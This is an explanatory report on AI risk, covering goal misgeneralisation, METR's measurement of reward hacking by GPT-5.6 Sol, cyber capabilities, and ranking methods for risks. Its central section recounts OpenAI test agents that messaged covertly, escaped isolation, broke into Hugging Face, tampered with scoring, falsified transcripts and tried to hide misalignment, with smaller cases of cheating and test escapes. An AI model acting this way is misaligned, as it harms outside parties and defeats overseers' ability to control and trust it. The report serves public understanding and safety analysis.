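A model can also go wrong even when the grader has scored every training case correctly. Suppose a developer trains an email assistant on 10,000 tasks, and in all of them the most recent instruction comes from the user. "Do what the user asks" and "do what the latest message asks" then lead to the same actions and rewards, so the developer cannot tell from the scores which rule the model has learned. If it learned the second, it will follow strangers' instructions when used in an office where strangers send email too. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training cases and pursues it competently after conditions change. Unlike the image classifiers that lost their skill in unfamiliar lighting, this assistant would still be skilled but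 would act for the wrong person. A stricter grader would not have helped, because the scores were already correct. The developer needed training tasks in which the two rules called for different actions.

Training for success may also encourage goals broader than the task at hand. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Hugging Face Incident* describes three possible levels of goals: succeeding at the current task, repeating the sorts of action that helped before, and gaining capabilities that make success more likely in general. Researchers call the last kind instrumental, since passwords, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any purpose. An agent could therefore seek them even if no designer rewarded it for having them.

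In everyday life, users have begun to see AI agents carry out requests in ways they did not intend. According to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. He wanted a place, but presumably expected the agent not to take it from someone else.

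### One model, three measurements

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test set has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

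GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
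|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

The scoring rule can change the result a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a human 20 hours, and it solves three, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 60% if they are discarded (three out of the remaining five) and 80% if they count as successes. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is therefore below 20 hours under the usual rule, which counts cheats as failures, and above 20 hours under the other two. Discarding the cheats also leaves only five results. METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks this way, and the upper limit of 11,400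 hours, more than five years of full-time work, rules out very little.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

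METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring because, if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to hide it, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. A future model that showed far fewer faults could worry METR more, because training might have taught it to evade the monitors. In one incident OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

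### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. Harm can come from deliberate misuse, as when a model helps a criminal carry out an attack. But the system has the ability before anyone asks for help, and a misaligned agent can use it without a malicious user. So can a well-behaved agent that a careless tester has connected to the wrong network. Identity checks and refusals may stop the criminal, but they do little about an agent that nobody asked to attack anything. Reducing that risk requires isolation, monitoring and better training.

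Some of the best evidence on such capabilities concerns cyberattacks. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The institute thinks it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

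Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system has to get past a program's defences and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises that the AI Security Institute uses. Mythos Preview succeeds at them 73% of the time. Each exercise tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to reach the end.

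Mythos Preview completed the whole simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If the first attack's 32 steps were independent and allowed no second tries, a 60% success rate would require about 98.4% reliability at each step. However, 6 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the results do not establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5.

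These networks were also easier targets than a well-run company's. The Decoder notes that they had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly protected networks than about banks or power stations. They do show that models can link the stages of an attack without help, which isolated exercises could not have shown.

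The evidence from biology is weaker. A randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory found no significant difference on the main outcome between those with and without access to mid-2025 models. This counts against the claim that those models could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. However, a trial of that size can miss a fairly large effect when few people succeed. For example, if 8 of 76 people had completed the work without a model and 16 of 77 with one, the success rate would have nearly doubled, but the difference would not be significant on a standard test (*p* ≈ 0.08). The models tested are also more than a year old.

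Several companies had already added extra safeguards to new models they released in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Their caution is compatible with the trial's result, since demonstrating a danger takes much more evidence than failing to rule it out. Biological and network attacks also differ in how much a model can do by itself. A software agent can carry out every step of a network attack, but a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells and equipment.

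### What changes when agents interact

Companies often run thousands of AI agents at once, but most tests examine one agent at a time and can miss multi-agent risks. *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can interact beyond meaningful human control, and argues that the EU's AI Act only partly addresses such risks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents, which includes multi-agent stability among its ten principles.

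Communication can turn one agent's discovery into everyone's. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way round a restriction. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If 1,000 agents cannot communicate, on average about one of them will get past the restriction. If they can, there is a 63% chance that all of them will. Communication does not make the first discovery any more likely, but it greatly increases the damage that could follow. By dividing up the work, a group of agents can also complete a task that is too long or too difficult for any one of them.

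A developer that tests each agent separately will see neither effect. The developer may also misjudge how an agent behaves among other agents, because their messages may change what it does next. For example, the email assistant that learned to obey the latest message would be safe on its own but risky around other agents, whose messages it would obey.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended many of these agents to work alone and without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and later a way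 to reach the internet.

On 4 July the agents' activity caused that service to fail. OpenAI's security team repaired the service and later rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders of that response did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, although another team had noticed both messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

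OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board. The evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

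Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did next. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents joined experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

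About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected the activity to Hugging Face. The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

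The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its answers. But they had also read the paper describing the evaluation, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Many agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not have, when they could have submitted the answers they already had.

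The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Interfering with the scoring process is reward tampering, a more serious form of the same problem than exploiting a weak test by copying an answer, because developers rely on scores both to train a model and to judge whether it is safe.

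Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, suggested that the agents may not have treated their actions as cheating. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". The records that OpenAI and the investigators released in August make this harder to believe. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued toward the goal. A second stopped because the action would cause real harm to outside infrastructure, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents declined to take part, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

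The broad outline of what happened seems reliable, since OpenAI's account and the outside investigation agree on it, but exact counts and motives are less certain. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked. There was so much text that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

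### Loss of control and the UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the incident, on 21 September 2026. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel speaks of loss of control when people cannot reliably steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. Under this definition, the loss need not be permanent or worldwide, and the system need not be hostile.

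In the press release Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, repeats a long-standing warning from researchers that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. All three conditions were present in July, when the agents were trying to cheat an evaluation, could find and combine unknown security flaws, and had a way out of OpenAI's test environment. Removing any one condition would probably have prevented the breach. A misaligned agent that lacks the ability to pursue its goal can't achieve it, and a capable one in a sealed environment can do harm only if somebody lets it out or acts on what it produces.

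In the brief, the panel finds that several layers of protection failed at once, including network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. According to the press release, the default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The panel is more worried that current training methods can give agents goals nobody assigned, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. If so, better security may not be enough, because a future agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026) reports that the panel had already warned in its July report that there are no scientific guarantees against agents violating instructions.

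The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, and the web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that the panel estimates neither the probability nor the timing of one. The panel does not treat this uncertainty, or the fact that OpenAI stopped the agents, as evidence that people will keep control of more capable agents. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but, in keeping with its mandate, makes no recommendations. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which limits what anyone can infer from the OpenAI incident.

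Whether the July events count as a loss of control depends on what "reliably" means. OpenAI started shutting down the runs on the day its alarm went off, so people could stop the agents once they knew about them. But for more than a week before that, nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining them in any useful sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has no doubt that the events count. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he speaks of "significant loss of control events" and says OpenAI lost a large part of its computing infrastructure to the agents.

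It may be more useful to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental compromise of the means of control. The July breach belongs somewhere in between. Christiano and Wiblin put it nearer the top than most people would, arguing that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. But they also note that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, and nobody can say from one incident how likely they are to disappear in a future system.

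### Misalignment or careless security?

Many commentators think OpenAI and the panel have made too much of the incident. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that the task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so a system that circumvents restrictions and hacks servers is doing the sort of thing its makers built it to do. He attributes the incident to sloppiness by OpenAI, not to a rogue agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, stresses that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from taking high-risk actions, to measure their full ability.

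Others object to the way people describe the events. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the hack a systems problem more than an alignment problem and prefers the dry style of an accident report to descriptions of agents as "giddy with excitement". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that he considers such cases misalignment but doesn't think they resemble the science-fiction scenario of machines beyond human control. He added that AI companies benefit from stories about how powerful their products are.

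OpenAI's own findings give the sceptics considerable support. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these evaluations. Ordinary precautions the company already had would probably have prevented the incident.

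Even so, CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security, because the behaviour began before the hacking tests and extended beyond them. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents tried more often to probe hidden files and system settings, and forbidden communication between them also increased. In one training task, an agent that had been asked to recreate a piece of software, but not to break into anything, found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks the secret communication began when agents carried over habits from tasks on which they were allowed to work together, which looks like goal misgeneralisation.

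Weak isolation also doesn't explain why some agents refused to join in. Isolation determines what an agent can do, and all the agents worked in the same environment, read the same messages and had the same way out. The difference in their behavior must have another cause, perhaps their tasks, the order in which they read messages or chance in how the models generate text.

Other companies' models have behaved this way too. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Anadolu reports that Anthropic's models escaped from test environments three times, and that the AI Security Institute saw one of them create fake accounts imitating real people to attempt cyberattacks, then try to hide its tracks. Several of these cases also involved security tests, so they do not fully answer Newport's objection. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol answer it better,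 because the model cheated on software tasks that did not ask it to hack anything.

A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose one in 50 unprotected agents tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The ChatGPT safeguards would reduce that to one in 5,000. The experiments that OpenAI launched on 8 July involved tens of thousands of agents. At that rate, four out of 20,000 would still try. If one of them found a way through and could tell the others, the low average rate would offer little protection.

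The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* connects the dispute to an old division among AI safety researchers. Some try to make systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, while others concentrate on external controls that should work even if a system pursues something else. The July evidence suggests that external controls are the quicker remedy, since OpenAI already had several that it had not applied. It is weaker evidence of how long those controls will keep working as agents improve, which is what worries the UN panel.

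Counting how often agents try to leave their environment, as well as how often they succeed, could help separate the two explanations. Stronger isolation should reduce successful escapes but leave the number of attempts roughly unchanged, whereas better training should reduce both. METR's concern about concealment also applies, because if monitors miss attempts, the count would fall just as it would if alignment had improved.

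## How does a panel turn opinions into an order of priority?

After the July breach, experts looking at much the same records disagreed over whether OpenAI's agents had misaligned goals or OpenAI had been careless. An advisory council that includes experts from both sides still has to tell a government how much such an event matters compared with, say, the loss of entry-level jobs. Its members can negotiate a text that most of them accept, place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, answer a survey in several rounds, or meet to compare the risks directly. The procedure they choose can change the order of priority even if their opinions stay the same.

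### Agreement without a ranking

The two international panels on AI negotiate a text but don't rank the risks in it. For the *International AI Safety Report*, outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers incorporate the comments "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which can comment on an assessment of their own products but cannot veto it.

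The UN panel's 40 members wrote their July report in about a month and a half. The National reports that they included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. At the launch, Maria Ressa told reporters that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing.

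Governments find the conclusions of this procedure hard to dismiss. The members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, so no government can easily call the report a rival's propaganda.

The main weakness is that a text everyone can accept may hide how worried some members are. Suppose 30 of 40 members put the chance of a certain disaster at 2% and the other 10 put it at 30%. The average is 9%, but only 10 members would support a sentence that put the chance above 5%. The panel would probably settle for saying that nobody can rule the disaster out, which all 40 accept. A panel whose members all put the chance at 0.1% could publish the same sentence, so a reader could not tell the two panels apart.

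This matters most for emerging risks, because members have the least shared evidence about them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes such risks, warning that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability. Similarly, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the first international report, explains that it often offers no confident view because scientists are still working towards a consensus.

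The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effects on jobs or about terrorists or criminals using AI to make biological weapons. On jobs, it cites one study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark. The panel is cautious about both risks because the evidence is thin or conflicting, so its caution does not mean that it ranks them low.

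Bengio argued to reporters that policy advice should stay out of the panel's work because mixing preferences with truth distorts the truth. He thinks this happened to some extent when governments wrangled over the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The same argument applies to ranking risks. Scientists can estimate how many people a risk might kill or put out of work, but they can't rank a risk of deaths against a risk of job losses without deciding how much each outcome matters.

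### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments have to make decisions about AI before the evidence they need exists. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, then when a study appears 18 months after researchers collected its data, the newest systems will be able to complete tasks about 6 to 23 times as long as before.

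The panels' own reports also take time to publish. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and released their report in February 2026. They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach doesn't strictly contradict the February assessment, because OpenAI stopped the agents, but an official who had ranked loss of control low because of that assessment would have had good reason to reconsider.

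The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. Its thematic briefs let it respond sooner, and the brief on the July breach appeared about ten weeks after the attack began. Bengio and colleagues try to look ahead, using OECD scenarios and forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Governments can use these to plan, but the forecasts and scenarios rely on judgement where direct evidence is missing.

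Despite the dilemma, acting early and waiting may not be equally risky. Ressa pointed out that some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. Governments can at least try to repeal a bad rule, though companies and officials may by then have built their work around it. Bengio advised decision-makers to choose measures that would hold up whether AI progress stalls or accelerates. This helps them choose measures but not rank the risks.

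### A grid of likelihood and impact

The UK government ranks risks, and its National Risk Register covers threats as different as floods, terrorism and power cuts. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk has a department or other public body responsible for assessing it.

The owner first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. This rule is meant to avoid comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The owner then scores the likelihood and the impact of that scenario from 1 to 5. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the scores, and each risk goes into one of the 25 cells of a matrix.

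The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy, security and the environment. The register has 95 entries, and a matrix makes them easy to compare. An official can see on one page that the government considers a pandemic both more likely and more damaging than a heatwave.

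Risks with the same score can also differ widely. The register puts a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill in the same cell as a failure of the drinking water supply. Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it. If the impact levels also covered a fivefold range, the expected loss from two risks in one cell could differ by a factor of 25. Likelihood bands are also hard to compare across types of risk, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A cyberattack with a 12% chance in two years has about a 27% chance in five, if the risk stays constant. It goes in the 5% to 25% band, but an accident with the same five-year chance goes in the band above.

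Cox (2008) makes a more basic criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showing that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. The simplest case is a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and loss both run from 0 to 1 and are each divided at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both numbers are above 0.5, "low" if both are below it, and "medium" otherwise.

| Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected loss |
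|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |
| 0.49 | 1.00 | Medium | 0.49 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The "medium" risk in the second row has nearly twice the expected loss of the "high" risk above it. In the last two rows, the "low" risk has more than twice the expected loss of the "medium" one. A government that spent its money from the top category down would wrongly put the risk with the smaller expected loss first in both pairs.

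Only comparisons between "high" and "low" risks are safe, because the expected loss is always above 0.25 for a "high" risk and below 0.25 for a "low" one. If risks are spread evenly over the matrix, only one pair in eight consists of a "high" and a "low". Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) points out that many users nonetheless believe the colours reflect an underlying numerical order.

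The errors are worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. In the last two rows of the table, likelihood and loss add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, every "medium" one has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so an official would do better to choose at random than to follow the ratings. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, since chatbots make small factual errors every day but have never caused a mass-casualty disaster. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects real and artificial examples of such errors, and repeats a case from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

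Defenders of matrices accept much of the mathematical criticism. Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent, and starts a discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that critics study the matrix apart from the information people put into it. He compares this to establishing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which reveals little about how patients use the drug.

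His reply is reasonable for a group that uses the matrix to find out where its members disagree. It is much weaker for a government that allocates money by category, because Cox shows that this method cannot allocate money effectively. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, rather than abolishing them. Publishing the estimates beside the ratings would remove much of the danger, since anyone who saw 0.49 next to 0.26 would know the first risk was larger.

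The UK matrix has no entry for AI itself. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Owners of other risks must show how AI could make those risks worse, for example by speeding up cyberattacks. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, adds that the science and technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The public matrix therefore does not show whether the government ranks losing control of AI above or below a risk such as flooding.

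### Anonymous estimates in several rounds

A matrix usually records one agreed score for each risk, whereas a survey can keep every expert's estimate. The Delphi method, which researchers at the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, also lets experts learn from one another. In an early trial, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven specialists how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The researchers questioned each specialist separately over five rounds and passed on relevant information without revealing who had supplied it. By the end, the highest estimate was two to three times the lowest.

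In a modern Delphi study, the organisers send all panel members the same questions. After each round, they send a summary of the spread of answers and the main arguments. They stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing much.

Anonymity prevents a famous professor or the most talkative member from dominating, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment. There is some evidence that this improves accuracy. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. Many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence of how well experts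 judge the risk of an AI disaster that has never happened.

A typical error in Delphi studies is to treat agreement among the experts as evidence that they are right. Suppose nine experts put the chance of some failure at 10%, and a tenth puts it at 60% because she has seen a worrying test result. The average is 15%. If she adopts the majority's estimate in the second round, the average falls to 10% and the panel looks unanimous, but its estimate no longer reflects the test result. If she instead describes the test and the others raise their estimates to 40%, the average rises to 42%. Organisers who circulate only the scores make the first outcome more likely.

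Further rounds cannot correct a badly chosen panel. If most members work in computer security, they may agree on the danger of hacking but know little about employment. Members who disagree with the majority may also be more likely to drop out, so the answers can converge even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The average and the worst case

Experts who can give only a single severity score have to leave out part of what they think. An expert who expects a risk to be either trivial or disastrous may pick the middle of the scale, even though she considers that outcome unlikely. Organisers can avoid this by asking each expert to divide 100% probability among the severity levels.

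The table shows three invented risks on a scale from 1 to 5. In the calculation of expected deaths, level 1 counts as one death and each further level as ten times as many as the level before, up to 10,000 at level 5.

| Risk | Probability of levels 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Mean level | Chance of level 5 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 / 0% | 3.0 | 0% | 100 |
| B | 40 / 10 / 0 / 10 / 40% | 3.0 | 40% | about 4,100 |
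| C | 0 / 0 / 50 / 50 / 0% | 3.5 | 0% | 550 |

Risks A and B have the same mean level, but B has a 40% chance of reaching the worst level and A has none. Two panels using the same answers from the same experts could rank these risks differently. A panel that ranks by the mean puts C first and treats A and B as equal, while one that ranks by the chance of the worst level puts B first and treats A and C as equal.

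The mean is misleading here because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 9 deaths and moving from level 4 to level 5 adds 9,000, but each raises the score by one point. Ranking risks by expected deaths avoids this problem, but only if the organisers can attach numbers to the levels, which is much harder for a risk such as weaker democracy.

Ranking by the worst case can also mislead. A risk with a 1% chance of level 5 and a 99% chance of level 1 would rank above one that is certain to reach level 4, although the first has an expected death toll of about 101 and the second 1,000. The order also depends on small probabilities that experts find hard to estimate. Two experts who feel much the same about a risk may write 1% and 3%, a threefold difference. If a panel publishes both rankings, readers can at least see which risks change position.

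Averaging a panel's answers can hide whether the experts are unsure or disagree with each other. The 40/10/0/10/40 split for risk B could mean that every expert is unsure how bad the outcome would be, or that 40% are certain the risk is trivial and another 40% are certain it is catastrophic. In the second case, at least one of those groups is badly wrong, and a discussion or a well-designed experiment might show which. The published average is the same in both cases, so readers need the individual answers or a measure of disagreement to tell them apart. The same caution applies to the Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues.

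### Comparing risks face to face

Long before anyone ranked AI risks, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to rank environmental ones. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of its managers and specialists spent nine months comparing 31 problems, including radon in homes, pesticides and hazardous waste sites. Separate groups ranked the problems by the cancer they caused, other damage to health, harm to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as damage to property. The staff did not merge the four lists into one because they would have had to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as damaged lakes against human deaths.

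They then compared their results with opinion polls and with the agency's own programmes. The EPA's priorities matched the public's concerns better than they matched its staff's estimates of risk. The public worried a lot about chemical waste, and the agency put great effort into cleaning it up, but the staff considered waste sites a medium or low risk in most respects. They ranked radon and other indoor air pollution high, although neither the public nor the agency paid much attention to these.

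The experts and the public could rank the risks differently without either being wrong. The staff assessed the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it, and it might have become worse if the agency had spent the money elsewhere. They also deliberately left out whether people had chosen to take a risk and whether it was spread fairly across different groups. Someone who lives next to a waste dump may care about both.

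The EPA's outside scientific advisers reviewed the exercise in *Reducing Risk* (1990). They ranked oil spills among the relatively low ecological risks, only 18 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. They ranked habitat loss and climate change much higher because they gave more weight to how much of nature was affected and for how long than to the shocking pictures a spill produces for a few weeks. Habitats disappear gradually, but over large areas.

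Psychologists had meanwhile found a pattern in the public's rankings. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes a study in which members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements followed the number of deaths per year fairly closely. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but they also considered whether a risk could kill many people at once, whether they could control it, and how well scientists understood it.

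Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built these concerns into a method for ranking risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, tried it on an imaginary school whose pupils faced 22 risks, including bus accidents and lightning. The organisers first define the risk categories, choose the attributes that matter to people, and write a short summary sheet for each risk. Each sheet gives low, best and high estimates of annual deaths, the largest number of people who might die in one event, and how well scientists understand the risk. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group and agree on a group ranking, then rank them alone again. They also state how much weight they give each attribute, so the organisers can calculate a second ranking and show participants where it differs from their own.

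The first step, dividing risks into categories, can change the ranking. If one category causes 900 deaths a year and another causes 600, the first ranks higher. If the panel splits the first into two categories with 450 deaths each, both rank below the second, even though the total number of deaths is the same. The EPA based many of its 31 categories on how its programmes were organised. Lists of AI risks have overlapping entries, so their rankings can be distorted in the same way.

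In the second part of the study, 218 professional risk managers tested the method. Their own rankings agreed reasonably well with those calculated from their weights, and most participants were satisfied with the results. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes were most important. This suggests that members of an international panel may be able to agree on an order without first agreeing on their values. However, agreement was lower for one subset of the risks, and risk managers are not representative of the public. Willis and colleagues (2004) later added ecological risks and tested the method on ordinary citizens, with broadly similar results.

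Deliberation takes a lot of time, and the result can depend on who is in the room and who speaks first. If members rank the risks alone before and after the discussion, the organisers can see how far the group moved each person, but not whether it moved them in the right direction. The method also depends heavily on the summary sheets. Researchers can fill in a sheet on school bus accidents from decades of records, but a sheet on loss of control would have a low estimate of zero deaths, a high estimate that might run into the millions, and a best estimate that depended almost entirely on which experts the organisers had asked.

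## How did 272 experts rank 24 AI risks?

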